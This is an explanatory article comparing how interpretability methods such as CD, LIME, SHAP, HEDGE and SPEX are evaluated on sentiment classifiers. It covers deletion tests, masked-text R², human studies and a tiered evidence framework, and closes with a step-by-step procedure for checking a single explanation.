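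The two tests favor different kinds of score. CD leaves most of a word's joint effects out of its score, so the score is closer to a fixed coefficient or to a rating of the word alone. Deleting a word also removes its joint effects, so a method that omits them from its scores will sometimes pick the wrong word. In the four-case model, "waste" has an effect of 2.0 alone but 3.8 beside "good". If a review has "waste" beside "good" and also contains a word whose effect is 3.0 in any context, scoring each word alone would rank that word above "waste", and the deletion test would count this as a mistake.

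Context dependence can hardly explain CD's poor result on the deletion test, though Chen and colleagues say the result confirms Jin and colleagues' objection that CD's scores depend on context. Leave-one-out scores depend on context completely, and they did better. The test is about one review with all its context, so if anything CD's scores depend on that context too little.

The low correlations of 0.23 and 0.31 come from applying CD to BERT, for which Jin and colleagues had to extend rules written for an LSTM. These results are evidence against that extension. None of these comparisons included CD-T, the later version with rules for attention.

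So neither ranking settles whether CD is a good method, because that depends on what the user wants to know. CD does well on the correlation and separation results, which are the relevant ones for finding out which sentiment the LSTM attaches to "my favorite". Those results are nearly irrelevant to a user who wants to know which words to remove to change the label, and leave-one-out or LIME is the better choice for that purpose.

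### Scattering a phrase

Chen and colleagues test phrases by scattering the words of the top-ranked span through the sentence and measuring the average fall in probability, which they call the cohesion score. On the LSTM, HEDGE's spans scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, against 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD. They take the higher scores as a sign that HEDGE captures important phrases better.

The differences are about one percentage point or less. Longer spans may also have an advantage, because scattering ten words disturbs a sentence more than scattering two. Both methods can select very long spans, so Chen and colleagues capped them at five words in their human test, but they do not mention a cap for this test.

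Cohesion also differs from interaction. The four-case model only checks which words are present, so scattering the words of "waste of good" does not change its output, and the phrase's cohesion score is zero even though the interaction is 1.8. A high score shows that the order or closeness of the words matters, which an additive model of word presence cannot represent, but a low score does not show that the words act separately.

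### Asking people to guess the label

Chen and colleagues showed nine crowd workers 100 IMDB reviews, each with the top word or phrase from several methods. The workers guessed from each explanation whether the model had predicted positive or negative, or answered that they could not tell. The share of guesses that matched the LSTM's prediction was 0.89 for HEDGE, 0.85 for LIME, 0.82 for leave-one-out, 0.68 for ACD and 0.56 for KernelSHAP, the lowest. The test did not include CD's own scores, so the result for ACD's clustering is weak evidence about them.

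A gap of four points on 100 reviews could easily be chance. The baseline has a bigger problem. The workers could see the reviews, and the LSTM classified 87% of them correctly, so a worker who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have scored 0.87, about as well as the best methods did.

The workers seem to have used the explanations. BERT was right 97% of the time, but workers given HEDGE's explanations matched its predictions only 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possible reason is that a span of at most five words reveals less about a network that relies more on context.

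The test is too easy for the question about "good", because a reader would guess NEGATIVE from "waste", "waste of" or "waste of good". An explanation can get a perfect score without showing how the words combined. A faithful explanation of a strange classifier would score lower because people would not expect the classifier's behaviour.

Jin and colleagues asked people to rank explanations by how much each made them trust the model. For BERT on SST, SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD and a gradient-based version of SHAP. But more trust is only good if the model is reliable. LIME's explanation of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow was useful because it made people trust the classifier less.

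### Predicting the output on masked texts

The most informative test for interactions is whether an explanation can predict the classifier's output on new masked versions of the review. In 2025, Kang and colleagues ran this test on 160 film reviews, mostly from IMDB, with 20 in each of eight length groups. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They masked words at random and calculated R² between the surrogate's predictions and the classifier's actual outputs on 10,000 masked texts per review.

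| Words in the review | LIME | Additive fit to random masks | With pairs of words | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.66 | not feasible | 0.87 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.63 | not feasible | 0.82 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.62 | not feasible | 0.76 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.61 | 0.61 | not feasible | 0.73 |
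| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |

The second column of results is for a linear model fitted to the same kind of random masks that the test uses, so it is close to the best that any additive explanation could do. LIME is within 0.01 of it at every length. LIME therefore falls short because it gives each word a single score, and better sampling would hardly help. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, word scores cannot explain a quarter of the variation, and adding scores for pairs of words explains nearly three quarters of that remainder.

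Softmax cannot be the reason, because Kang and colleagues used the class score for POSITIVE, not the probability. This result is the best evidence that the criticism of LIME applies to real transformers and not only to invented models. It also makes LIME's failure on BERT in the deletion test look even more like a problem with that experiment.

More masked texts would not fix the word scores either. When Butler and colleagues quadrupled the number of masked texts for reviews of 256 to 512 words, an additive model stopped improving, while ProxySPEX, which includes interactions, kept improving.

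SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive than it looks, because its runs could cover practically every text in the test beforehand. A review of 11 words has only 2,048 masked versions, and SPEX was allowed about 16,000 runs. For the longest reviews it used about 43,000 runs and still left 29% of the variation unexplained.

A more basic limitation for someone interested in one review is that the test, like SPEX itself, mostly uses texts with about half their words missing. An additive fit may be much better on texts close to the original review, but even then a high R² does not rule out an interaction between two particular words, as the four-case model showed.

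A method can also fail the test because it was designed for a different purpose. SHAP's R² falls from 0.62 on the shortest reviews to −17 on the longest, which is far worse than always guessing the average output. Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text, but they don't have to predict the output when half the words are missing.

Kang and colleagues also ran a deletion test that depends on interactions. They used each surrogate to choose a set of words whose joint removal should change the output most. In the four-case model, leave-one-out scores of 3.8 for "waste" and 0.3 for "good" would lead to removing both words, which lowers the class score from 2.3 to 0. A surrogate that includes the interaction would lead to removing only "waste", which lowers the score to −1.5. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as methods that score all pairs. On longer reviews,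 where those methods are too slow, SPEX beat the additive methods.

### Do word highlights help people?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

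Guo and colleagues give one reason to expect this. An explanation is calculated from the input and the prediction, so it adds no information about the case for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Someone who wants to know whether a review is negative can read it, so highlights can help only by making people notice something they would have missed.

Reading the review does not answer questions about the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two newsgroup classifiers would work better in the real world. The better one was 69.0% accurate on web pages, against 57.3% for the other, but it scored lower on the held-back posts (88.6% against 94.0%). After seeing six posts with up to six highlighted words each, most workers chose correctly, and they did better with LIME than with the method that removes words one at a time.

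Users may prefer written explanations to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people rate both kinds of explanation for a classifier that detects fake reviews. The highlights came from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. A large language model wrote the other explanations around cues that ten people had mentioned in interviews about how they spot fakes. Participants rated the written explanations higher on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

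Those ratings don't show that the written explanations were true. A text designed around what people already look for will tend to sound right even if the classifier used something else, so it could mislead them. The result may also not carry over to sentiment. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, but Naveed and colleagues consider word highlights effective where particular words mark a class, and they give sentiment as an example.

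### Five tiers of evidence

These many tests measure different things, so a common standard would be useful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a framework that compares scores for words, interacting words and interacting spans on the same four properties. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, November 2026) presents a broader framework, TRUST, with five tiers, each of which requires stronger independent evidence than the one before.

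| Tier | What a method needs | CD-T | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an accurate model, a faithful explanation and a relevant purpose | partial | partial |
| 2 | review against independent expertise, at a realistic cost in time | partial | partial |
| 3 | stable results that mean the same to everyone involved | partial | unaddressed |
| 4 | success on dozens of datasets, including some with known answers | partial | partial |
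| 5 | new predictions that later experiments confirm | unaddressed | unaddressed |

The grades for CD-T concern its explanations of a BERT model that reads pathology reports and assigns a score for prostate cancer. Urologists found the highlighted text relevant to the diagnosis. But CD-T finds those words through a circuit of attention heads, and Sanchez and Yu see no clear evidence that doctors can translate such a circuit into clinical reasons.

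The SPEX paper grades its method on questions that require facts from several articles. Annotators had marked the relevant facts, but only as a flat list, without recording which facts the model needed to combine. Sentiment would pose the same problem. If annotators mark "waste" and "good" in a review, we can use their marks to check whether an explanation found the right words, but not whether it found the right interaction.

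The grades are brief illustrations on one application each, and neither application is sentiment analysis. Yu also helped develop CD, CD-T and SPEX, which makes the low grades more credible. The highest grades went to a method based on random forests, but its success is less informative because Yu co-developed it too and it inspired the framework.

The sentiment studies mostly lack tests like those in a heart disease study that Sanchez and Yu describe. Biologists reviewed the method's top-ranked gene interactions mixed with middle-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments then confirmed four of the five interactions the method had predicted. The nearest equivalent for text is Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup experiment, where removing the words that people rejected made the classifier better on new pages.

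### A checking procedure

Someone with a LIME or CD explanation of a single review can borrow from most of these tests in a few minutes.

1. **Write down a claim that the classifier could contradict.** "The word 'good' made the NEGATIVE label less likely in this review" will do. "The model focuses on 'waste'" is too vague to test.
2. **Check the set-up.** Make sure the software explains the predicted class, and note whether the scores refer to probabilities or class scores. Try it on a toy classifier that outputs 1 whenever "waste" is present. "Waste" should get a score near 1 and the other words nearly 0.
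3. **For LIME, repeat the run and test the fit.** Use several random seeds, then calculate R² on new perturbed texts that played no part in fitting the surrogate. If the ranking changes or R² is low, do not interpret small differences between words.
4. **Compare with random deletions.** Delete the top-scored words and record the fall in probability. Do the same with equally many random words, several times. If the falls are similar, the explanation has not found the words that matter.
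5. **Measure any claimed combination directly.** Run the classifier on the four versions of the review with and without "waste" and "good", and apply the four-term formula to the class scores. If a subtraction of CD scores disagrees, go by the four runs for what the words did to the output. Then put a neutral word in place of each deleted one, to see whether broken grammar caused the result.
6. **Predict a new case before running it.** If "good" really makes "waste" worse, "a waste of good actors" should get a higher NEGATIVE score than "a waste of actors". If it does not, the finding may still be true of the original review, but it is not a rule that the classifier follows elsewhere.
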